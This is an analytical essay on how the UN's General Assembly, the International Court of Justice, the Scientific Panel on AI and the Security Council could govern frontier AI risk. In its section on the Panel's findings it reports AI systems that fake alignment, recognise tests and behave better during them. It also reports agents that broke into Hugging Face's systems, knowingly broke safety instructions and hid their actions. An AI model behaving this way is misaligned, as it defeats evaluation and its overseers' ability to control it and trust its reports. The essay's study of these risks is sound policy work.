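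Nothing in Russia's draft resolution on AI governance would permit or ban a training run. According to Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), the draft has 13 points and affirms the UN as a forum for discussing non-military AI. РАПСИ reports that it also stresses technology transfer and "digital sovereignty", roughly a country's control over its own digital systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and China, India and Brazil were among the states in favour.

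EconoTimes reports that much of the opposition was about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real talks in that process had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, and РАПСИ mentions an accusation that it focused too much on open-source code. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, replied that his country had removed the most contentious passages and never meant to split the consensus. He said some opponents disliked that the draft gave priority to developing countries and expressed concern about a few companies and states holding most of the technology.

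The vote also did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because there was no secure funding for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft some votes. In February 2026 the Assembly had approved the Panel's members by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and America's allies in Europe and Asia in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. A year earlier, the Second Committee had passed a text on information technology by 174 to 2, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). So most of the 57 were not rejecting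 UN work on AI as such. The United States does reject it, and in the February debate an American diplomat called the Panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

The vote is therefore weak evidence of what governments think about frontier AI risk. It is better evidence that the Assembly's AI resolutions do not reflect a settled world consensus. The earlier texts contained few demands and passed without a vote. A proposal to limit training runs would be far more demanding, and a dispute over mandates and priorities was already enough to produce 57 votes against.

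The draft goes to the full Assembly in December 2026. A simple majority should be enough, because development isn't on the Charter's list of important questions. If the Assembly decided to treat the draft as an important question, it would need a two-thirds majority. In November it received 79 of the 136 votes cast for and against, and two-thirds would have been 91.

### Asking the Court what the law already forbids

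Without waiting for a new rule, governments could ask the International Court of Justice whether existing law requires states to stop this kind of risk. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Assembly request an advisory opinion on "any legal question", and no state can veto the request. The opinion isn't binding, but a government that defies it has to explain why its reading of the law is better than the Court's.

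The Assembly doesn't need to be united to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. It requested the nuclear weapons opinion in December 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, slightly less than two-thirds of the votes for and against. The Court still answered, and said it would not consider how the votes were distributed. A coalition the size of the one behind the Russian draft could therefore put a question about AI to the Court. The Assembly is also the safest body to send the question. The Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's own question about nuclear weapons because the legality of weapons was outside that agency's field.

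The most promising existing law is the duty to prevent cross-border harm. It goes back to an early twentieth-century dispute over a private smelter at Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged land in the American state of Washington. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held more broadly that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

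The duty covers risks as well as harm that has already happened. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on hazardous activities that define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The 3 percent run fits that description closely. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments often refer to the Commission's work.

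The Court's July 2025 opinion on climate change gave the duty much more force. The Assembly had requested the opinion without a vote in March 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges concluded unanimously that customary international law requires every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to use "all means at its disposal" to prevent significant harm to the climate system from activities under its jurisdiction or control. This is a duty of due diligence, meaning a state must make a serious effort but need not guarantee success. The effort required depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It includes assessing risks, taking precautions when the science is uncertain, and notifying and consulting other states where appropriate. A state can also breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies.

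Under this reasoning, the United States would have to at least find out how dangerous the Californian run was, impose safeguards and consult the countries at risk. If no known safeguard could lower the risk below 3 percent, due diligence would arguably require stopping the run. In ruling so, the Court would be applying a duty the United States already owed to other countries rather than creating a new ban, so it would not need the power to legislate for the world.

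This argument has several gaps. The climate opinion is about the environment, and the Commission's articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A laboratory leak clearly qualifies. A disease that a terrorist engineers with a model's help is physical enough, but the harm comes through the terrorist's crime rather than directly from the company's activity. Opposing lawyers would argue that the 1949 principle applies only when a state knows what is happening on its territory, and that nobody knows a training run will end in disaster. The reply is that due diligence covers risks a state could have discovered, so a government can't escape the duty by declining to look.

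Evidence would be a bigger problem. In the climate case, the judges could rely on the IPCC's reports, which the participating states accepted as the best available science. There is no comparable agreement about the size of frontier AI risk. The Panel published its preliminary report only in July 2026, and no court could assume the 3 percent figure.

Even if the International Court of Justice gave a favourable opinion, the United States and China would decide for themselves whether to act on it. Neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so a threatened state would usually be unable to sue them there, and either could veto any penalty in the Security Council. The opinion would have more effect in national courts and parliaments, where people who already want regulation could use it.

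The judges might also find that no rule applies, and companies would quote that as permission, even though Judge Bedjaoui warned against such readings in 1996. Careful wording would lower this risk. In 1994 the Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted", and the Court could not give a complete answer. In 2023 it asked what obligations states have to protect the climate, and the Court answered with a list of duties. A request about AI would do better to follow the 2023 model and ask what states must do to prevent catastrophic harm from systems that companies develop on their territory.

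## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325, which set up the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, is the General Assembly's most practical step on AI so far. Governments adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), without a vote. Its twelve paragraphs give neither body the power to make decisions about AI itself.

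### What the Assembly asked the Panel to do

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity". A member from Brazil takes no instructions from the Brazilian government, which makes it easier for her to report things it would rather not hear. For the same reason, she can't commit Brazil to anything, let alone accept a risk on behalf of Brazilians.

The Panel produces one report a year "synthesizing and analysing existing research", along with shorter briefs when it sees fit. It doesn't test models. It may consult outside experts informally, but the Assembly gave it no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data, so it may never learn of a worrying test result that a developer keeps to itself.

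The reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report that the Californian company's run has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone and explain which safeguards would lower that figure, but it could not tell the United States to stop the run. The July 2026 report contains no policy recommendations. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says this was deliberate.

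That line is not always clear. In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that rules on liability and oversight need to ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Read literally, this would rule out the 3 percent run and many safer ones. But the Panel didn't say how large the potential must be or who should stop such systems from being built or deployed, so a government can agree with the sentence and carry on as before.

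### Who sits on the Panel, and who objected

The Secretary-General proposed the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

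The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its charge of overreach is weak as a legal claim, because the Assembly can start studies and create subsidiary bodies. The charge makes more sense as a worry about what such a body might lead to.

The United Kingdom told the Assembly that trust in the Panel's independence and rigour was among the "essential ingredients for the Panel's legitimacy". Legitimacy in this more modest sense means that governments have good reason to believe the Panel, which they can have even if the Panel has no right to rule.

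The Assembly requires candidates for the panel to disclose all conflicts of interest, which a June 2025 draft had only encouraged. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China have two members each, so only four of the 40 members come from the countries where companies build nearly all frontier models.

Even so, four of the Panel's members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments widely agreed on shielding the Panel from such firms but disagreed about whether to shield it from governments too. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over it, while richer countries fiercely opposed any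 channel for political influence.

Funding is another weak point. The Secretariat has to support both bodies "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages voluntary contributions, including from the private sector, as long as they are public. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that assesses it. Disclosure would make this conflict of interest visible but would not remove it.

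### How the exclusion of military AI hardened

The June 2025 second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact of 2024. This left at least some room to argue that the new bodies could look at military AI where it affected everyone's safety.

By July the draft no longer left that room. In the fourth revision, also titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the resolution and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". The Assembly adopted this wording almost unchanged. It is in the preamble, where drafters usually put background rather than instructions, but the Panel treats it as a firm limit. Its July 2026 report left out military AI and the military aspects of the malicious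 use of chemical and biological technologies.

Civilian and military projects can pose the same frontier AI risk. If the Californian company carried out its 3 percent run under contract to the American army, the model and the danger would be the same, but the Panel could not assess the project and the Dialogue could not discuss it. A government could therefore keep a dangerous project away from both bodies by handing it to the defence ministry.

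Limiting the Panel to civilian AI narrows its coverage more than it weakens its science. If the Panel shows that developers can't reliably control civilian AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision), readers can infer that an army using similar methods would have similar trouble.

### What the Panel found about catastrophe and control

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chiefly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel concluded that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave the example of people without expertise using AI for cyberattacks or biotechnology, and also warned that developers could lose control of the systems.

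The Panel found that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows significantly as developers give them more freedom to act. Current oversight can miss a system that pretends to share its developers' goals, or one that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Evaluators therefore can't reliably tell whether a model passed a safety test because it is safe or because it detected the test.

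The Panel also cited a report that AI developers use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The Panel thinks faster progress makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might outsmart people would be harder to control.

These findings support taking the risk seriously, but they don't support the 3 percent figure or any other. The Panel attached no probability to a global catastrophe. It said that how much AI could contribute to deliberately created pandemics is poorly understood. Its members affirmed broad agreement with the report but didn't have to endorse every point.

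In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions that could produce it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

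The Panel offered two lessons that call for different remedies. The more immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity problems that they know how to fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If that is right, better cybersecurity may not be enough, because later agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

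A single incident that people managed to stop is far less severe than extinction, as the Panel acknowledged. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the brief as a warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. That seems to be about the strongest claim the incident can support.

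A hostile government could exploit the brief's limited review. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" in time for the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Giving up some checking for speed was probably sensible, because assessments in this field are often out of date after a year.

### Two days in Geneva

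The Assembly set up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation". It brings together governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups once a year for up to two days. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Frontier risk fits under two of its seven listed topics, the development of safe systems and robust human oversight, but no topic mentions catastrophe.

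The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so at least 30 of the UN's 193 members did not. It was still far more inclusive than earlier AI talks. Roberto Viola called it the first dedicated gathering of all UN members on AI governance in the European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

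*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, puts total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 13 hours, leaving too little time to negotiate a limit on training runs.

The Dialogue produces a summary, which its two co-chairs write. Governments don't vote on it or sign it. In 2026 the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

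- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

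None of the four specifies how much catastrophic risk is acceptable or when a developer should stop. The first comes closest, since it calls for weighing opportunities against risks, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A government that would accept a 3 percent chance of extinction for the sake of new medicines could endorse it, and so could one that would accept no chance at all.

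Several civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They wanted to prohibit, among other things, social scoring and AI that adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence include no such prohibition. Even if the co-chairs had included one, it wouldn't have been binding, because two ambassadors can't impose duties on other countries by summarising a meeting.

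### The common understandings of 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have the harder task of holding consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea have been the co-chairs since October 2026.

Governments had considered something firmer. The June 2025 draft promised a substantive chapter on AI governance within a wider review of the Global Digital Compact, and the July draft called for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration. A declaration wouldn't have bound anyone either, but governments would have had to negotiate its wording line by line, which tends to reveal what each will accept.

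The resolution does not define what counts as agreement. If the co-chairs follow the common UN practice of consensus, any government can block a passage by objecting. The Assembly's committee vote of November 2026 suggests that there will be many objections. Any agreement would also cover only priorities, so the best realistic result might be that governments name loss of control as one of them. That would go further than they did in Geneva, but it would not change the legality of any training run.

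The common understandings then feed into the review of the Compact, at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly "may" decide then whether the terms of reference of both bodies continue, whereas the June draft said that it "shall" review them. The review could therefore close the Panel, leave it unchanged or give it more work. The Panel has offered to take on "new tasks as set by Member States", and the Assembly could, for example, ask it to estimate the danger of particular kinds of training run without needing a treaty to do so.

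### What separates talk from a decision

To authorize or forbid the 3 percent run, a body would need at least five things that the Assembly did not give the Panel or the Dialogue.

| What a decision needs | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate to permit or ban | Must stay "non-prescriptive" | May only "discuss" and "share" |
| A threshold for acceptable risk | Reports evidence without setting a limit | No limit among the four areas of convergence |
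| A voting rule | None in the resolution | None in the resolution |
| An addressee with a duty to obey | Governments may ignore its reports | Governments may ignore the summary |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The Assembly could pass another resolution letting the Panel recommend a threshold or giving the Dialogue a voting rule. It could not give either body more power to bind states than the Assembly itself has.

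The missing threshold is a different problem, because better evidence wouldn't supply it. A surgeon may be the best judge of whether an operation has a 3 percent chance of killing a patient, but the patient still decides whether to have it. If the Panel voted 39 to 1 that a training run was safe enough, its members would be going beyond their expertise. They would be deciding how much risk everyone else should accept, which nobody at risk has authorized them to do.

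On 21 September 2026, 22 countries called for exploring a stronger international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### Whether shared evidence has to come first

It may be too early for a decision. Governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and a limit based on guesswork could block a harmless model or let a deadly one through. Shared evidence would make a sensible limit easier to agree on and harder to dismiss. That evidence could also matter in court, because a state's duty to prevent cross-border harm covers risks the state could have discovered. When the Panel launched its report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

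The history of climate policy seems to support this reply. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. In December of that year the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty, which governments adopted in 1992. The IPCC's work gave the negotiators a common starting point.

The same history is a poor argument for waiting, though. In 1990 the IPCC thought unequivocal detection of the strengthened greenhouse effect was probably at least a decade away. Governments negotiated anyway, and agreed in the climate treaty that a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They had also given the negotiators a separate mandate to write that treaty, whereas Resolution 79/325 contains no such mandate.

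The science also did not settle the hard choices. The 1992 treaty commits governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, but they did not agree on a limit of 2 degrees of warming until 2010. They have never adopted a general voting rule for the treaty's meetings, so they still decide by consensus. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1990.

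Four years passed between the founding of the IPCC and the climate treaty, and AI may advance too quickly for a delay that long. The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over four years, the slower rate would bring nearly seven doublings, or tasks more than a hundred times as long, and the faster rate would bring twelve, or tasks more than four thousand times as long. The trend may well break before then, and longer tasks don't necessarily mean greater danger. But the Panel warns that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to act on it.

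Involving governments more closely in the science would slow the Panel down. The IPCC's assessment cycles take six or seven years, partly because governments review drafts and approve the summaries. That approval makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The AI Panel can publish within months, but a government that dislikes the result can say it never agreed to it.

Frontier AI also differs from climate change in who holds the evidence. Scientists could measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. A numerical limit on risk may reasonably wait until the evidence improves, but a duty to disclose test results and admit outside inspectors can't wait in the same way, because better evidence depends on it. The Assembly could recommend such a duty at the 2027 review,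 but only the governments that host the companies, or a body able to bind those governments, could make them comply.

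## The Security Council's power to bind states

The Security Council is the only UN organ that could order the United States or China to admit inspectors or stop a training run. A veto could block the order, but the Council would first need the legal power to give it. That power depends on several articles of the Charter together.

### From the Charter to a binding order

Suppose the Council wants every state to prevent training runs like the Californian company's, which have a 3 percent chance of killing everyone. Under Article 24 of the Charter, member states have given the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and have agreed that it acts on their behalf. To use its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, the Council must find a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. Nobody has attacked anyone, so the Council would have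 to find that the training runs are a threat to the peace.

The Council can then take measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport and "other means of communication". The list is open-ended, and some lawyers think it covers digital networks, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). The Council could therefore order states to stop selling chips to a country, or to cut a data centre off from the internet. If it considers such measures inadequate, Article 42 lets it take military action.

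Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 1971 the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution binds states depends on its language, the discussions behind it and the Charter articles the Council relied on. If the Council "decides" that states shall stop training runs, they must comply, but if it only "urges" them to stop, the resolution is advice, even if all 15 members voted for it.

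Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under other treaties. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to surrender two of its citizens accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty allowed it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice declined to intervene on Libya's behalf because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty. Similarly, a government couldn't avoid a Council ban on chip exports by citing a trade agreement.

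### How far a "threat to the peace" can stretch

The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace. The drafters in 1945 were mainly worried about armies crossing borders, but the Council has since applied the term much more broadly. In 1992 it treated Libya's failure to renounce terrorism as a threat, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it described any act of international terrorism as one. It has also called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat, even where nobody was about to use them.

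In its boldest such finding, the Council determined in resolution 2177 of September 2014 that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security, though no state or armed group had caused the outbreak. But it used the finding only to make recommendations, such as that governments lift travel restrictions and send medical staff. It has not yet based a binding order on a disease.

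The Council was more cautious about COVID-19. In July 2020 it said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, which falls short of an Article 39 finding. By then COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people, compared with about 2,600 deaths from Ebola when the Council called that outbreak a threat. Much of the difference was political, since the United States and China had spent months arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. Security Council Report describes Article 39 findings as fundamentally political rather than strictly legal, which gives the Council a lot of latitude.

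A terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon would fit easily within these precedents. A developer losing control of an AI system would be harder to fit, because it would be a future danger that nobody intended, and the Council has never made a finding quite like that. Ebola was unintended but was already killing people when the Council acted, while weapons proliferation was a future danger that came from people who wanted to do harm. The Council could now cite a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026, although nobody died. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped".

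I think the Council could lawfully find that frontier AI risk is a threat to the peace. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from a human enemy, and if the Council had to wait for the first catastrophe before acting, it would be useless against a risk of extinction.

### When the Council makes law for everyone

For most of its history, the Council gave orders about particular crises. It might impose an embargo on one country and lift it when the crisis ended. In 2001 it began to do something closer to legislating by giving every state general duties with no end date.

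It adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. The Council ordered all states to:

- make it a crime to finance terrorism, and freeze terrorists' assets
- deny safe haven to terrorists and bring them to justice
- control their borders so that terrorists cannot move freely

Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified. Governments that had never agreed to the treaty now had to follow large parts of it. The Council didn't define terrorism, so each government could use its own definition, and some used theirs against peaceful opponents.

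Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The Council ordered all states not to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council also required them to pass and enforce laws against attempts by non-state actors to obtain these weapons, secure dangerous materials and control their export.

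The monitoring is fairly light. For each resolution, the Council set up a committee of all 15 members, and states report to it on what they have done. Every member state filed a first report under resolution 1373, and more than 180 have done so under 1540. The counter-terrorism committee also visited eight countries in 2025, including Norway, Chad and Turkmenistan, according to the United Nations' *Terror Threat Becoming More Complex as Extremists Harness New Technologies*. At that pace it would need about 24 years to visit every member state once. Its expert staff also publish summaries of gaps in what states have done, most recently on Africa, as the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026) reports. Only the Council itself, not the committee, can punish a state that ignores its duties.

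Several governments objected that 15 states were making law for everyone else. India warned in the 2004 debate that this could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member, also had doubts about the Council legislating, but voted for the resolution. The legal objection is that the Charter gave the Council power to respond to particular emergencies, while general rules were supposed to come from treaties, which bind only the states that accept them.

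Defenders reply that Articles 39 and 41 don't require a threat to come from one country or a measure to expire. Every state also accepted Article 25 when it joined the UN, and most have since gone along with both resolutions. I think this reply mostly succeeds on competence but is less convincing on legitimacy. States that joined in 1945 agreed to something like a police force, not a legislature, and states that file reports to avoid trouble with the United States haven't really agreed to a legislature either.

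Resolution 1540 also required little of the permanent members. It did not limit their nuclear arsenals, and it restricted people whom almost every government wanted to restrict. A resolution on frontier AI would mainly restrict large, profitable companies in two of the permanent members.

### A resolution on AI modelled on 1540

The wording of the clauses below is invented, but they follow resolution 1540 fairly closely. The comments after each clause describe what would be hard to define or verify.

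1. *"The uncontrolled development of highly capable AI systems is a threat to international peace and security."* This is the Article 39 finding. Nothing needs verifying yet, but someone has to define "highly capable", because the later clauses depend on it.

2. *"No state shall support any non-state actor that attempts to develop such systems without the required safeguards."* In resolution 1540, a non-state actor is someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". With that definition, a government could arguably exempt a company simply by giving it a licence. The clause would have to name companies directly. It would also have to name government laboratories, since otherwise a defence ministry could carry out the same run.

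3. *"All states shall adopt and enforce laws that prohibit such development."* The easiest rule to write would cover any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years and fall well below the limit. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but it would need tests that work, and the Scientific Panel found that some models recognise tests and behave better during them.

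4. *"All states shall account for and secure advanced AI chips and the weights of covered models, and control their export."* Inspectors can count chips, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are much harder to control. A guard can notice that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original where it was.

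5. *"All states shall require developers to test covered models and shall report serious incidents to the committee."* Dario Amodei asked the Council in September 2026 for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). A government can report only what it knows, so a company that hides an incident from its own regulator also hides it from the UN.

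6. *"A committee of the Council shall examine states' reports and may send experts to data centres."* The 1540 committee visits only states that invite it, so this goes further than the model. The experts would have to check what the chips were computing without copying trade secrets, and nobody has shown that this works across a large, uncooperative data centre. The committee would also include the two countries that host most of the chips.

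7. *"Nothing in this resolution weakens duties under other treaties or approves development below the threshold."* The first half follows resolution 1540, which protected existing arms treaties. Those treaties also supplied definitions and, for nuclear and chemical weapons, professional inspectors. There is no comparable AI treaty, so the committee would have to start almost from nothing.

Amodei also asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Much of that law already exists, because resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw any attempt by a non-state actor to make such a weapon, whatever tools it uses, and to outlaw knowingly helping. The resolution does not cover a company that releases a model without intending harm but could have foreseen that someone would use it to develop such a weapon.

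Some clauses, such as those on counting chips and reporting incidents, could work without the others, though they wouldn't stop the 3 percent run.

### Whether the Council could authorize the risk

The Council's authorization of the 1991 Gulf War lifted the Charter's ban on states using force. In resolution 678, adopted on 29 November 1990 by 12 votes to 2 with China abstaining, it authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive out Iraqi forces if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The resolution limited who could act, for what purpose and after what date, but did not require any state to take part.

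No treaty prohibits dangerous training runs, so a similar resolution on AI would have far fewer prohibitions to lift, but it might still affect a state's other duties. If the United States has a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, its lawyers could argue that the Council's permission overrides that duty for the 3 percent run.

Judges have disagreed about a similar argument. British troops in Iraq held Hilal al-Jedda for three years without charge. Britain argued that a Council resolution authorizing detention for security reasons took priority over his right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain's highest court largely agreed in 2007, although Article 103 mentions only "obligations" and the Council had merely given permission. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for al-Jedda. It said judges should presume the Council doesn't intend states to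 violate human rights unless the Council clearly says so, and that this resolution had not obliged Britain to detain anyone.

On the European Court's approach, a vague Council text welcoming AI development would not change the duty to prevent harm. A resolution that explicitly approved the 3 percent run would be a harder case. Article 103 is about conflicts with treaties, but many lawyers think the Council can also set aside ordinary customary duties when peace requires it.

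The Council would still need to explain how the run served peace. It could, for example, ban dangerous runs everywhere and then allow a single, closely supervised project, to stop a reckless race between countries. Its authorization would then lift a prohibition, as in any licensing system. This is the most plausible way for the Council to have a legal power to authorize AI risk.

Even then, the permission would settle only what states owe one another, because under Article 24 the Council acts for member states, not for the people at risk.

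### The legal limits

The Council's power is broad, but Article 24 of the Charter requires it to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles, which include keeping the peace, promoting human rights and respecting the equality of states. A ban on training runs that could kill everyone fits these well if it applies equally to all countries. A resolution that let one country's company endanger people everywhere else for profit would be much harder to reconcile with them.

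The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. Governments often rely on this rule, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Once the Council had found a threat, the United States couldn't defeat a binding ban by arguing that activity in a Californian data centre is a domestic matter.

The best-known judgment on these limits came from a tribunal that the Council itself created in 1993 to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, the first person to stand trial there, argued that the Charter gave the Council no power to create courts. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber agreed to consider his argument and declared that the Charter does not treat the Council as "unbound by law", but it ruled against him. Article 41 does not list courts among the measures the Council may take, but the judges held that the list only gives examples and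 that the Council has wide discretion over which measures to choose.

*Tadić* would support the case for an AI inspectorate, because if the Council can create a criminal court under Article 41, it can probably create a body to inspect data centres.

The *Kadi* case is about how states carry out the Council's orders. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. He had no hearing and didn't know the evidence against him. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his right to defend himself and his right to property. The court reviewed only the European law that implemented the Council's resolution, not the resolution itself, but without that law no one in the EU would have had to freeze his money.

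If the Council listed an AI company for forbidden training runs and ordered states to cut off its supplies, EU law would require the Dutch firm ASML to stop dealing with the company's suppliers. An EU court could well strike down that requirement if the company had no chance to see and answer the evidence. The Netherlands then could not enforce the ban in its own courts, but would still have a duty to the Council to do so. To avoid this, the Council should give companies reasons and a way to appeal before it lists them. After criticism like Kadi's, it created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list.

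Peremptory norms are rules so basic that no state or treaty may set them aside. They include the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression, and most lawyers think the Council can't override them either. But it is hard to show that these norms forbid the Council to permit the 3 percent run. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, which a company trying to sell software doesn't have. A judge might extend a norm about killing to cover a risk this large, but existing law doesn't clearly require that.

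No court has a general power to review the Council's resolutions. The International Court of Justice can consider a resolution if it comes up in a case or a request for an advisory opinion, and other courts can refuse to apply one, as in *Kadi*. Either process might take years, which would be too late if a training run the Council had approved went wrong.

### What the Council has done about AI since 2023

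The Council has discussed AI often but adopted very little. The table lists its main meetings on AI from July 2023 to 24 November 2026. It also includes one meeting on scientific developments in general, because that meeting produced a formal text.

| Date | Type of meeting and organiser | Subject | Formal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Briefing, United Kingdom | AI's opportunities and risks for peace and security | None |
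| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting, Albania and the United Arab Emirates | AI, hate speech and disinformation | None |
| 21 October 2024 | Formal meeting, Switzerland | Scientific developments and security | Presidential statement |
| December 2024 | Briefing, United States | AI and security | None |
| April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting, Greece with France, South Korea and others | Safe and trustworthy AI for peace | None |
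| 24 September 2025 | Open debate, South Korea | AI and security | None |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict | None reported |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing, France | Safety risks of increasingly capable AI | None reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate, Latvia | Technology and conflict resolution | None reported |

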